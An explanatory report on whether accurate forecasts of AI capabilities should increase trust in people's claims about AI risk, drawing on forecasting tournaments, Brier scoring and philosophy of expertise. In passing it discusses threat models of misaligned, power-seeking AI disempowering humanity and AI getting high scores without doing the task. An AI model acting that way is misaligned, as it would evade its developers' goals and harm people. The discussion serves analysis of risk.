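# Whether accuracy on AI capability forecasts should transfer to trust in AI risk claims

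## Capability forecasts, risk claims and track records

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, such as the score a system will reach on a mathematics test by a given year. A risk claim is about how hard it is to align AI (to make it pursue the goals its developers intend) or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Many people make both. Capability forecasts can be checked within a few years, but most risk claims cannot, so readers may judge someone's risk claims by how accurately that person forecast capabilities. In this report, transfer means letting accuracy on one kind of question raise trust in someone's judgment on another.

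People argue this way about the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI's future. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He correctly predicted that training runs would cost more than $100 million in 2023, with enough revenue to pay for them, and that the focus would shift in 2025 from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer. But he expected chip factories to open faster than they did, and he predicted a flood of AI propaganda that mostly didn't happen. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

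In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario that extends to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's contributors first cited the accuracy of the 2021 essay ("He got it all right", followed by a list of exceptions), then described a future in which misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. This raises the question of how much the essay's accuracy should count towards believing the claim about misaligned AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues raised a similar question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* about two groups, one worried about AI and one not. They asked whether, if either group turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030, people should also trust its risk estimate for 2100, and how much, but they left the question open.

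### Two predictions side by side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also ran Rosenberg and colleagues' study, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One of its questions was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance. Superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in short-term forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%.

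In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

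Forecasts on the olympiad question could be scored after three years. The catastrophe question may stay open until 2100, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The catastrophe outcome is also harder to judge. Markers can say whether a set of proofs deserves a gold medal, but whether "a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects" has occurred depends partly on what one thinks those prospects ought to be.

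Olympiad gold is also one of many AI milestones, so a forecaster can look at how quickly the others were reached. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, reviewed AI experts' predictions about narrow tasks and judged that they had expected nine milestones to be reached by the time he was writing, compared with the ten that had been. No such list exists for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considered the comparisons people use instead, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and thought that none of them was informative about losing control of a superintelligent system.

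Feedback probably matters most for whether a person can get good at something. Klein had studied experts' successes and Kahneman their errors, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess masters have had that chance, and after a decade of serious play they can immediately recognise roughly 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. By contrast, the paper describes how Kahneman, early in his career, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but he still felt certain.

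People who forecast AI capabilities get new results each year to check their predictions against, even if the field keeps changing, but people who forecast AI-caused extinction have had none.

### How a forecast gets its score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast scores 0.25² = 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it does not, while a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 either way. Some researchers add the squared gap for the other outcome, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) uses this scale, on which a 75% forecast scores 0.125 if the event happens. Anyone comparing scores across studies therefore has to check which scale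 each study uses.

One question is not much of a test. If we treat the olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of about 0.95 and the domain experts' 8.6% about 0.84, where lower is better. Both are terrible, and the experts' lead could easily be luck. A set of questions is more informative. Levermore gave the experts' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. He calculated that they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected each development to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.27 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. So their timing was about right on the whole, though he attached important caveats.

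Calibration is a narrower idea, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a weather forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones will get a better Brier score.

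A track record is a person's scored past predictions, including the misses. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post criticising the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets stricter requirements: forecasts registered in advance, explicit numbers, wording that can't be reinterpreted afterwards, and a decent sample size. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay meets the first requirement but falls short on explicit numbers. It is written as a story, and he told Collier that its predictions about chip supply were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge". It seems fair to call the essay accurate only in a loose sense, because it can't be scored.

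Superforecasters do have scores. They emerged from a competition launched in 2011 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which five university teams forecast world events. The winning team, which included Mellers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, called its top performers "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. Skill was surprisingly consistent over time, which is hard to explain if accuracy is luck. The best forecasters did well on reasoning tests, knew more about politics, held their views less rigidly and changed their estimates often.

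Superforecasters earned their record on short-range questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011 or whether Brent crude would pass $115 a barrel that November. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement about the XPT, credits superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons" and treats domain experts as a group with a different claim to knowledge.

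### From capability to catastrophe

A capability forecast can come true without a catastrophe following, because the catastrophe requires roughly four things: developers build very capable AI, the AI has goals they did not intend, the safeguards against it fail, and the harm is irreversible. Capability forecasts test only the first. The olympiad result showed that AI could do hard mathematics by 2025, but not what such a system would try to do if it had free access to a company's computers.

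*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides its argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities, and *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their estimates with Carlsmith's own.

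| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Does a capability forecast test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and understands its situation is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | Yes |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% | In part, since useful systems attract buyers |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | No |
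| Some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the order of $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | No |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | No |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | No |
| All six | about 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters thought powerful AI more likely than Carlsmith did, and they also thought alignment more likely to be hard. They still ended up with a fifth of his overall risk, because they parted from him on the last three premises. (He has since raised his own figure to over 10%.)

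If Carlsmith's first premise came true tomorrow, multiplying out the column would raise his original estimate from about 5% to about 8%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians from about 0.2% to about 0.3%. The gap between them would grow from a factor of roughly 25 to roughly 30. Even this example overstates how much capability forecasts bear on the risk estimates, because the premise requires a system that outperforms the best humans at things like science, strategy or persuasion, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it, and a medal in mathematics is a small part of that.

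Carlsmith regards the last premise, that humanity's permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe, as substantially a matter of ethics because it depends on what one values. A forecasting record, good or bad, therefore does not bear on it very directly.

In *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objects that splitting the risk into a chain of steps that must all hold may push estimates down. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he notes a similar worry from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The superforecasters' numbers fit his objection to a degree, since they gave 1% for the whole chain, while their medians for the individual steps multiply to only 0.2%. But the mismatch might be partly an artefact, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of people's products.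 Even if Lifland is right about how to combine the steps, that doesn't make a mathematics score evidence about an AI system's goals.

Forecasters can also estimate the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if very capable AI is built. The same superforecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area) at 6%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

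### Three views of what a record is worth

Some people think trust should transfer because a good forecasting record shows good judgment in general. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) describes attending a conference as a journalist in 2015, being dismayed that everyone wanted to talk about AI risk, and writing a critical article. He now thinks he was plainly wrong about how much AI would matter, and he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers back then "much, much more". He also cites forecasts for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who come from that milieu, made at the end of 2024. He calls these forecasts very accurate, except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Matthews admits that trusting people on this basis is a blunt heuristic and that people in the community disagree a great deal with one another. He now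 works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith and paid for Rosenberg and colleagues' study.

The same reasoning applies equally to people who think the risk is low. A reader who commented on Rosenberg and colleagues' summary argued that if a long argument for danger fails to move "smart people, selected for good predictive track record" (here, the superforecasters), that is an extremely strong sign that the argument is not good enough. A poor track record can also count against a forecaster. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) notes that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. By 2022, Yudkowsky was publicly close to certain of doom from AI, and Garfinkel concludes that this confidence deserves no special weight. Garfinkel acknowledges that he
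picked the bad predictions and that a full survey would look better.

Trusting the people with the best scores does not always give a single answer either. Sempere (2023) observes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the forecasters FRI chose for its tournament.

Others hold that forecasting skill is specific to the subject in which someone acquired it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who predicts elections very accurately and then claims, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the claim, they say, because nobody expects the skill to generalise that far, and AI catastrophe is just as unlike anything on which a forecaster has a record. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* (2025) is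 more agnostic. Its author usually trusts forecasting sites but makes an exception for existential risk, because nobody knows whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones.

A middle view is that trust should transfer only to the extent that the two kinds of claim rely on the same skills or premises. Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters comes close to this view. He moved somewhat, but not very far, towards their lower estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their accuracy on long-term questions is less proven. He acknowledged that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, and that successful forecasters may be better at judging this. He was less inclined to defer to them at all on the ethical premise.

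On the middle view, Kokotajlo's track record gives some support to only part of AI 2027. He told Collier that he made his 2021 predictions by looking at existing technology and asking what the obvious next step was. AI 2027 forecasts the pace of progress in a very similar way, so his earlier success should count for something there. But the scenario's dangers depend on whether AI is aligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, misaligned AI could turn on humans, while if AI is successfully aligned, power would be concentrated among a few company owners and officials. Readers would need some other reason to think one outcome more likely than the other.

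## When success on one question is evidence about another

Philosophers have studied the more general problem of how people can judge experts who know much more than they do. It goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether anyone could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and can't evaluate the subject directly. A reader is often in the same position when two AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe.

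Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments are hard to use, because a layperson usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Biases are often easier to spot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. But he thinks track records may be the best evidence.

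### Predictions that anyone can check

A layperson seems to need the right answers to check an expert's past ones, and someone who knows the right answers hardly needs the expert. Goldman's solution is that a layperson may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. If an astronomer keeps getting eclipses right, a layperson can infer that the astronomer has some special information and a method for using it, without understanding either.

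A correct answer is less likely to be luck when the question has many possible answers. Goldman's examples include a doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands and the engineers who worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. A yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, is much easier to get right by guessing. Lucky guesses are less likely when a forecast has to name the test, the score and the month.

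A layperson can check capability forecasts in the way Goldman describes, but he claims only that a good record verifies someone's expertise "within that domain". An astronomer's record of predicting eclipses is a reason to trust their next eclipse prediction, but not much of a reason to trust their views on whether people will ever live on Mars. It is less obvious whether AI capability and AI risk belong to the same domain. Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skills to apply them to new questions. A forecaster who extends trends in test scores has data and a method, but neither helps much in working out what goals an AI system will have. A forecaster who started from a detailed account of what training does to a system might know things relevant to both capability and risk.

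Goldman also shows why counting experts can mislead, which matters for people who, like Matthews, trust a whole community because of its record. An expert's belief is evidence to the extent that the expert is more likely to hold it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of believing that alignment is hard if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Learning that this expert believes it multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 60%. Learning that a second, equally reliable expert independently believes it too multiplies the odds by 1.5 again and raises the probability to 69%.

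If the second expert just copies the first, the reader should stay at 60%. Goldman proves that the same is true if the second expert copies only some of the time, as long as they are equally likely to copy a true belief and a false one. But an expert who isn't fully independent can still add evidence by listening to a colleague's reasons and looking hard for objections before agreeing, because a bad argument might not have survived. So if many good capability forecasters took their views on risk from the same few writers, the number who agree overstates the strength of the evidence, unless they tested the arguments themselves. The same applies to sceptics who all rely on one rebuttal.

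### Subjects with no outside test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens in "subtle" subjects, where laypeople have no test that shows them who was right. Nguyen gives number theory as a plausible example, since most people can't tell a good proof from gibberish. Car repair isn't subtle, because anyone can see whether the car starts.

Non-experts can sometimes judge expertise in a subject they can't test themselves, if it is linked to one with an obvious test. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subject with neither an obvious test nor such a link a cognitive island, where people need expertise of their own to recognise it in others. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples.

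On these definitions, AI capability has obvious tests and the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe does not. Whether accurate capability forecasts should increase trust in risk claims therefore depends largely on whether the two are linked in the way that engineering and physics are. Reactors give people a reason to trust particle physics because engineers use the physics to build them, and the reactors would probably fail if it were badly wrong. Most capability forecasts don't depend on risk claims in this way. Someone can extend a trend in test scores without any opinion on alignment, and a mistaken opinion wouldn't make the forecast worse.

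Arguments for AI catastrophe use forecasts of powerful AI as a premise, but the forecasts mostly don't depend on those arguments. Similarly, a working reactor is evidence for the physics that engineers used to build it, but hardly evidence for a theory that nuclear power will lead to war, even though that theory also depends on reactors working.

AI risk is probably not a complete island, because people can already check some smaller claims about how AI systems misbehave. Nguyen also describes near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but outsiders struggle to use them, and suggests that high-end finance was one before the mortgage crash. Carlsmith's last premise, which is ethical, looks much more like an island.

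One of Nguyen's cases, adapted from the philosopher Karen Jones, favours transfer. Someone with generally good moral judgment knows they tend to miss racial insensitivity, so they ask a friend, Jed, about a Halloween costume. Jed says it's insensitive. They can't see the problem themselves, but they trust Jed because he has shown good judgment on moral questions they can both assess. A defender of transfer could say the same about an accurate capability forecaster. However, the inference works only if the two parts of the subject aren't isolated from each other. That is plausible for moral questions, which probably draw on the same sensitivity, but people dispute whether it holds for capability and risk.

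Nguyen worries mainly about people whose judgment is already bad. On an island they have to use that judgment to choose their experts, so they choose bad ones, who then confirm their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without any laziness or bad faith. Scored forecasts offer some protection, because a forecaster can't easily explain away a terrible Brier score. But readers still have to decide whose scores are relevant to AI risk. A worried reader might choose people who foresaw fast AI progress, while a calm reader might choose superforecasters with good records on world politics. Both would be following track records, but they could still end up with the opinions they started with.

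### Evidence about the person

When a capability forecast comes true, a reader may think better of the forecaster and may separately think that a particular view of AI is more likely to be right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two corresponding ways of choosing between conflicting experts, assessing how reliable the experts are and assessing the issue itself.

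*The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) gives a half-joking example of inferring a person's general judgment from their success on one question. It suggests finding the economists who believed that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when that view was unpopular, and investing in whatever companies they recommend. If there is a general ability to pick out the truth from competing claims, this should work at least a little.

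How well it works depends on two quantities. Imagine that every forecaster has some level of skill at forecasting AI capabilities and some level of skill at judging AI risk. Let r be the correlation between the two. If r is 0, skill at one is no guide to skill at the other, and if r is 1, the best people at one are also the best at the other. Readers can't observe skill directly, only scores, which mix skill with luck. Let v be the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between forecasters' scores that comes from skill. If someone scores x standard deviations above average on capabilities, then their expected skill at judging risk, in standard deviations above average, is

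r × √v × x

The factor √v lowers the result to account for luck, and r lowers it further to account for the move from capability questions to risk questions. The formula assumes that the two skills are linearly related and that luck on capability questions is unrelated to skill on risk questions.

Suppose a forecaster is 2 standard deviations above average on capabilities, which is roughly the top 2% if scores follow a bell curve. Suppose also that half of the variation in scores is luck, so v = 0.5. The table shows the result for three values of r.

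| Correlation between the skills (r) | Expected skill on risk, in standard deviations above average | Chance of being better than average on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 91% |

These numbers are illustrative. Psychologists have measured how forecasting skill correlates across other subjects, but nobody can measure r for existential risk because no one's forecasts about it have been scored.

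More capability forecasts wouldn't help much if r is low. Quadrupling the number of similar questions would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, and with r = 0.3 the expected skill on risk would rise from 0.42 to 0.54. Even a perfectly reliable test would raise it only to 0.6. Past a certain point, readers would learn more from a few scored questions about how AI systems misbehave than from another hundred benchmark forecasts.

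The formula also works only if x comes from a complete record. Suppose the forecasters in a group make 20 predictions each and get half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Someone who gets ten right and ten wrong is exactly average, so x = 0. If admirers remember all ten hits but only two of the misses, they will think the success rate was 83%, which would put x at about 2. With r = 0.8, they would credit this person with well above average judgment on risk, which the full record doesn't support.

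A complete record can also mislead if the same habit produces correct answers to all the questions. Someone who always expects AI to improve faster than others do will score well in any period when it does, so ten correct forecasts may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A record is more impressive if the forecaster also identified the areas where progress would be slow. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has a mixed record here, since it predicted developments in both propaganda and chip factories too early.

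Someone can also be better than average on a subject without being an expert. Goldman points out that expertise requires knowing a fair amount about the subject, not just avoiding a few of the mistakes that nearly everyone makes. If almost nobody can judge the chance of an AI catastrophe, a person who is one standard deviation better than average still can't judge it very well.

If a good record on capability forecasts is evidence for a forecaster's claims about risk, it supports those claims equally whatever they are. If two forecasters have equally good records and only one of them is worried about catastrophe, the records give no reason to prefer either one's view of risk.

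### Evidence about the claim

Fast AI progress is evidence for any view on which fast progress was likely, whether or not anyone put a forecast on record. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each view by multiplying its probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that view is right, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a reader considers three views and then learns that progress has been fast. Again, the numbers are only illustrative.

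| View | Probability before | Probability of fast progress if the view is right | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, hard alignment | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 42% |
| Fast progress, easy alignment | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 42% |
| Slow progress | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 16% |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column. The worried view has slightly more than doubled in probability, so fast progress does have some bearing on it. But the reassuring view that also expected fast progress has gained exactly as much, so the odds between the two are still even. Both gains came entirely from the slow view.

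The risk estimate follows the same pattern. Suppose catastrophe has a 50% chance if the worried view is right and no chance otherwise. The reader's overall estimate rises from 10% to about 21%, but the chance of catastrophe given that one of the two fast views is right stays at 25%. Someone who had already ruled out slow progress would have started at 25% and had no reason to change that estimate. Fast progress should therefore have much more effect on people who doubted it would happen than on people who expected it and disagree about alignment.

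The middle column can be hard to fill in, because the reader has to work out what each view implies about the pace of progress, which means assessing the issue itself. *No Trespassing!* describes that approach as "extremely unpromising" for laypeople, because training gives experts a significant edge. This may be why many people fall back on track records. But a layperson can sometimes see that two views make an outcome equally likely without knowing exactly how likely, and that is enough to know the outcome can't decide between them.

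### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

The worried view gains support here through what philosophers of science call the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Newton's physics predicts the tides, so the tides are evidence for it. But the claim "Newton's physics is right and there is life on Mars" also predicts the tides. If a successful prediction supports any claim that implies it, then the tides support this combined claim too, even though they have nothing to do with life on Mars.

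*Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) defines a claim X, added to a hypothesis H, as an irrelevant conjunct if the evidence E is exactly as probable given H and X together as given H alone. In the example of the three views, E is fast progress, H is the claim that one of the two fast views is right, and X is the claim that alignment is hard. Fast progress has a probability of 0.8 given H and also 0.8 given H and X, so X is an irrelevant conjunct.

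Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that if E raises the probability of H, it also raises the probability of H and X together. They find that E supports the combined claim less than it supports H on two common measures of support, unless X is certain given H, and equally on a third. The table applies these measures to the example.

| Measure of support | One of the fast views is right | Progress is fast and alignment is hard |
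|---|---|---|
| Probability after, divided by probability before | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Probability after, minus probability before | 44 points | 22 points |
| Probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false | 8 | 2.9 |

The 22 points are half of the 44 because alignment has a 50% chance of being hard if one of the fast views is right. The proof shows that the gain for the combined claim always equals the gain for H multiplied by the probability of X given H. A worried person can correctly say that fast progress doubled the probability of their view, and a critic can correctly say that the evidence supports the forecast of fast progress much more than it supports the combined claim, because they are using different measures. In earlier work, Fitelson argued for the measure in the last row.

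Evidence can also support the package without supporting each part of it. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) explains that Fitelson's solution requires giving up the rule that evidence for a claim is evidence for everything the claim entails. The three views show why the rule fails. If alignment also has a 50% chance of being hard when progress is slow, the total probability that alignment is hard is 50% both before and after the evidence, even though the probability of "fast progress, hard alignment" doubles.

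Some readers will think that alignment is less likely to be hard if progress is slow, perhaps because researchers would have more time to work on it. If they put the chance of hard alignment under slow progress at 30%, fast progress would raise the total probability of hard alignment from 38% to 47%. This gives people who used to expect slow progress a reason to worry more. But the increase comes entirely from the slow view becoming less likely, and it doesn't help anyone choose between the two fast views.

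The same reasoning applies when a forecast fails. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, extended the problem to hypotheses that the evidence counts against. If progress had been slow, the probabilities of the worried view and the reassuring fast view in the example would each have dropped from 20% to about 6%. Slow progress would have made an AI catastrophe less likely overall, but it wouldn't have been evidence that alignment is easy. Likewise, Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast counts against his judgment as a forecaster, but it is very little evidence about whether AI is hard to align.

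### If one theory predicts both

Defenders of transfer can reply that accurate capability forecasts can be evidence about the difficulty of alignment if a single theory of how AI learns implies both fast progress and hard alignment. For instance, someone might hold that training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They could argue that AI will therefore improve quickly at any task that computers can score automatically, and that AI systems will end up with goals their developers never intended, because the highest-scoring behaviour is often not quite what developers wanted. If this person's capability forecasts came true, the success would seem to support the whole theory, including the part about goals.

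This is a good reply, but it works only if the evidence was more probable on this theory than on the reassuring alternative. In the example of the three views, suppose fast progress had a probability of 0.8 on the worried view, where alignment is hard, but only 0.4 on the view that combines fast progress with easy alignment. After fast progress, the worried view would have a probability of 53%, the reassuring fast view 27% and the slow view 20%. The odds between the two fast views would have moved from even to 2 to 1 in favor of the worried view, so the capability result would be evidence that alignment is hard.

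To get this result, the theory's supporters would have to have predicted something that people who expected fast progress and easy alignment thought less likely. "AI will improve quickly" doesn't qualify. A prediction about which abilities would improve first, and under which training methods, might qualify if the other side expected a different order. The theory's supporters would have a better case if they had also predicted that more capable AI would more often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, and that this would persist after developers tried to train it away. They would need to have written down the prediction, and what outcome would count against the theory, before the results came in, because people can adjust almost any theory to fit results they have already seen.

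The capability forecast also has to depend on the assumption about goals. One way to check is to remove the assumption and see whether the forecast still follows. If a trend line in test scores would have led to the same forecast, the claim about goals is an irrelevant conjunct, even if the two seem to fit together naturally. The olympiad result therefore gives the example theory little support, because someone could have predicted it from earlier mathematics scores without assuming anything about what goals AI systems acquire.

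A theory that passed this check would also strengthen the inference about the person. If a forecaster used the same knowledge to get the capability forecasts right and to judge risk, there is a specific reason to expect a high correlation between the two skills in that person's case. It is therefore worth asking accurate forecasters how they arrived at their numbers.

People who think alignment is easy can also offer a unified theory. They might hold that AI improves quickly because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and that it absorbs human concepts and values along with the skills. Fast progress is likely on this theory too, so a high mathematics score can't settle the disagreement between its supporters and people who expect training to produce unintended goals. Observing what AI systems do when they could get a higher score by cheating might settle it.

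## What scores can show about rare and final events

Some people want governments to act now on estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, before anyone knows what goals training tends to produce. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such estimate is reliable enough for this, and that a forecaster's track record can't change that. If they are right, readers can't use even a perfect record on ordinary questions to identify who is good at judging the risk of extinction.

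### What could justify an estimate

A forecaster who wants to justify a probability can sometimes count past cases. Insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing similar cases is harder in politics. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI has no past cases similar enough to count.

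A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid ruining the world's agriculture, though nobody has seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to do that damage. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this estimate much shakier than the asteroid calculation, and the estimate doesn't address whether people would lose control of the system.

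That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which a sceptical reader has little reason to accept unless the forecaster has been right before. But Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record can't support a forecast of extinction, because there are no comparable past cases, the event is rare, and learning the outcome takes too long.

The example of the election forecaster who announces an alien landing illustrates the lack of comparable cases. It is persuasive partly because the forecaster gives no evidence and partly because a landing within a year is so far-fetched. People who warn about AI usually do give arguments, which a reader can assess separately. But the example does show that the forecaster's record doesn't support the claim, since skill with polls and past results doesn't help predict an alien landing.

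### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

The problem with rare events would remain even if comparable cases existed. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor say the better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate. The first forecaster might be slightly better on everyday questions and still overestimate rare risks by a factor of thousands.

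Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, if the two answer different sets of questions.

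The number of forecasts needed to separate F from G depends on the scoring rule. Besides the Brier score, forecasters often use the logarithmic rule. Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. A 75% forecast scores −0.29 if the event happens and −1.39 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that separating F from G would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under Brier. They conclude that systematic overestimation of very rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

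The numbers are so large because F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred, and even then not by much. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage under the logarithmic rule is about 0.000025 per question, while luck makes each forecaster's score on a single question vary by about 0.5. The number of questions needed is roughly

(1.645 × s ÷ d)²

where d is F's average advantage per question, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance on a bell curve. When F and G answer different questions, s is about 0.7, which gives about 2 billion questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate was lower because they left out constant factors, so on their own assumptions they understated the problem.

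But this result depends heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Forecasters can be compared on the same questions, as they were in IARPA's competition. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of the questions, so nearly all of the luck would cancel out. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores would fall from 0.7 to 0.005, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would be about events rarer than 1%, and the other 99,000 wouldn't affect the comparison, so about 1,000 questions would be enough if they were all about events that rare.

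| How F and G are compared | Questions needed, logarithmic rule | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constant factors included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The same questions, all about events rarer than 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last two rows could be off by a factor of up to two, because the bell curve is a rough approximation when only a handful of the rare events happen. But they are low enough to show that overestimation can be detected in principle. Larger errors are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and if 1% had been right, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing none.

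No AI forecaster has a record like this, and existing forecasting competitions weren't designed to produce one. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) in *False Dichotomy Alert*, the IARPA competition used questions whose likelihood its question writers put between 10% and 90%. Over four years and more than 400 questions, superforecasting methods beat the comparison groups, with average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower. Those groups included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But F and G give the same answers to questions in that range, so no number of such questions could distinguish them.

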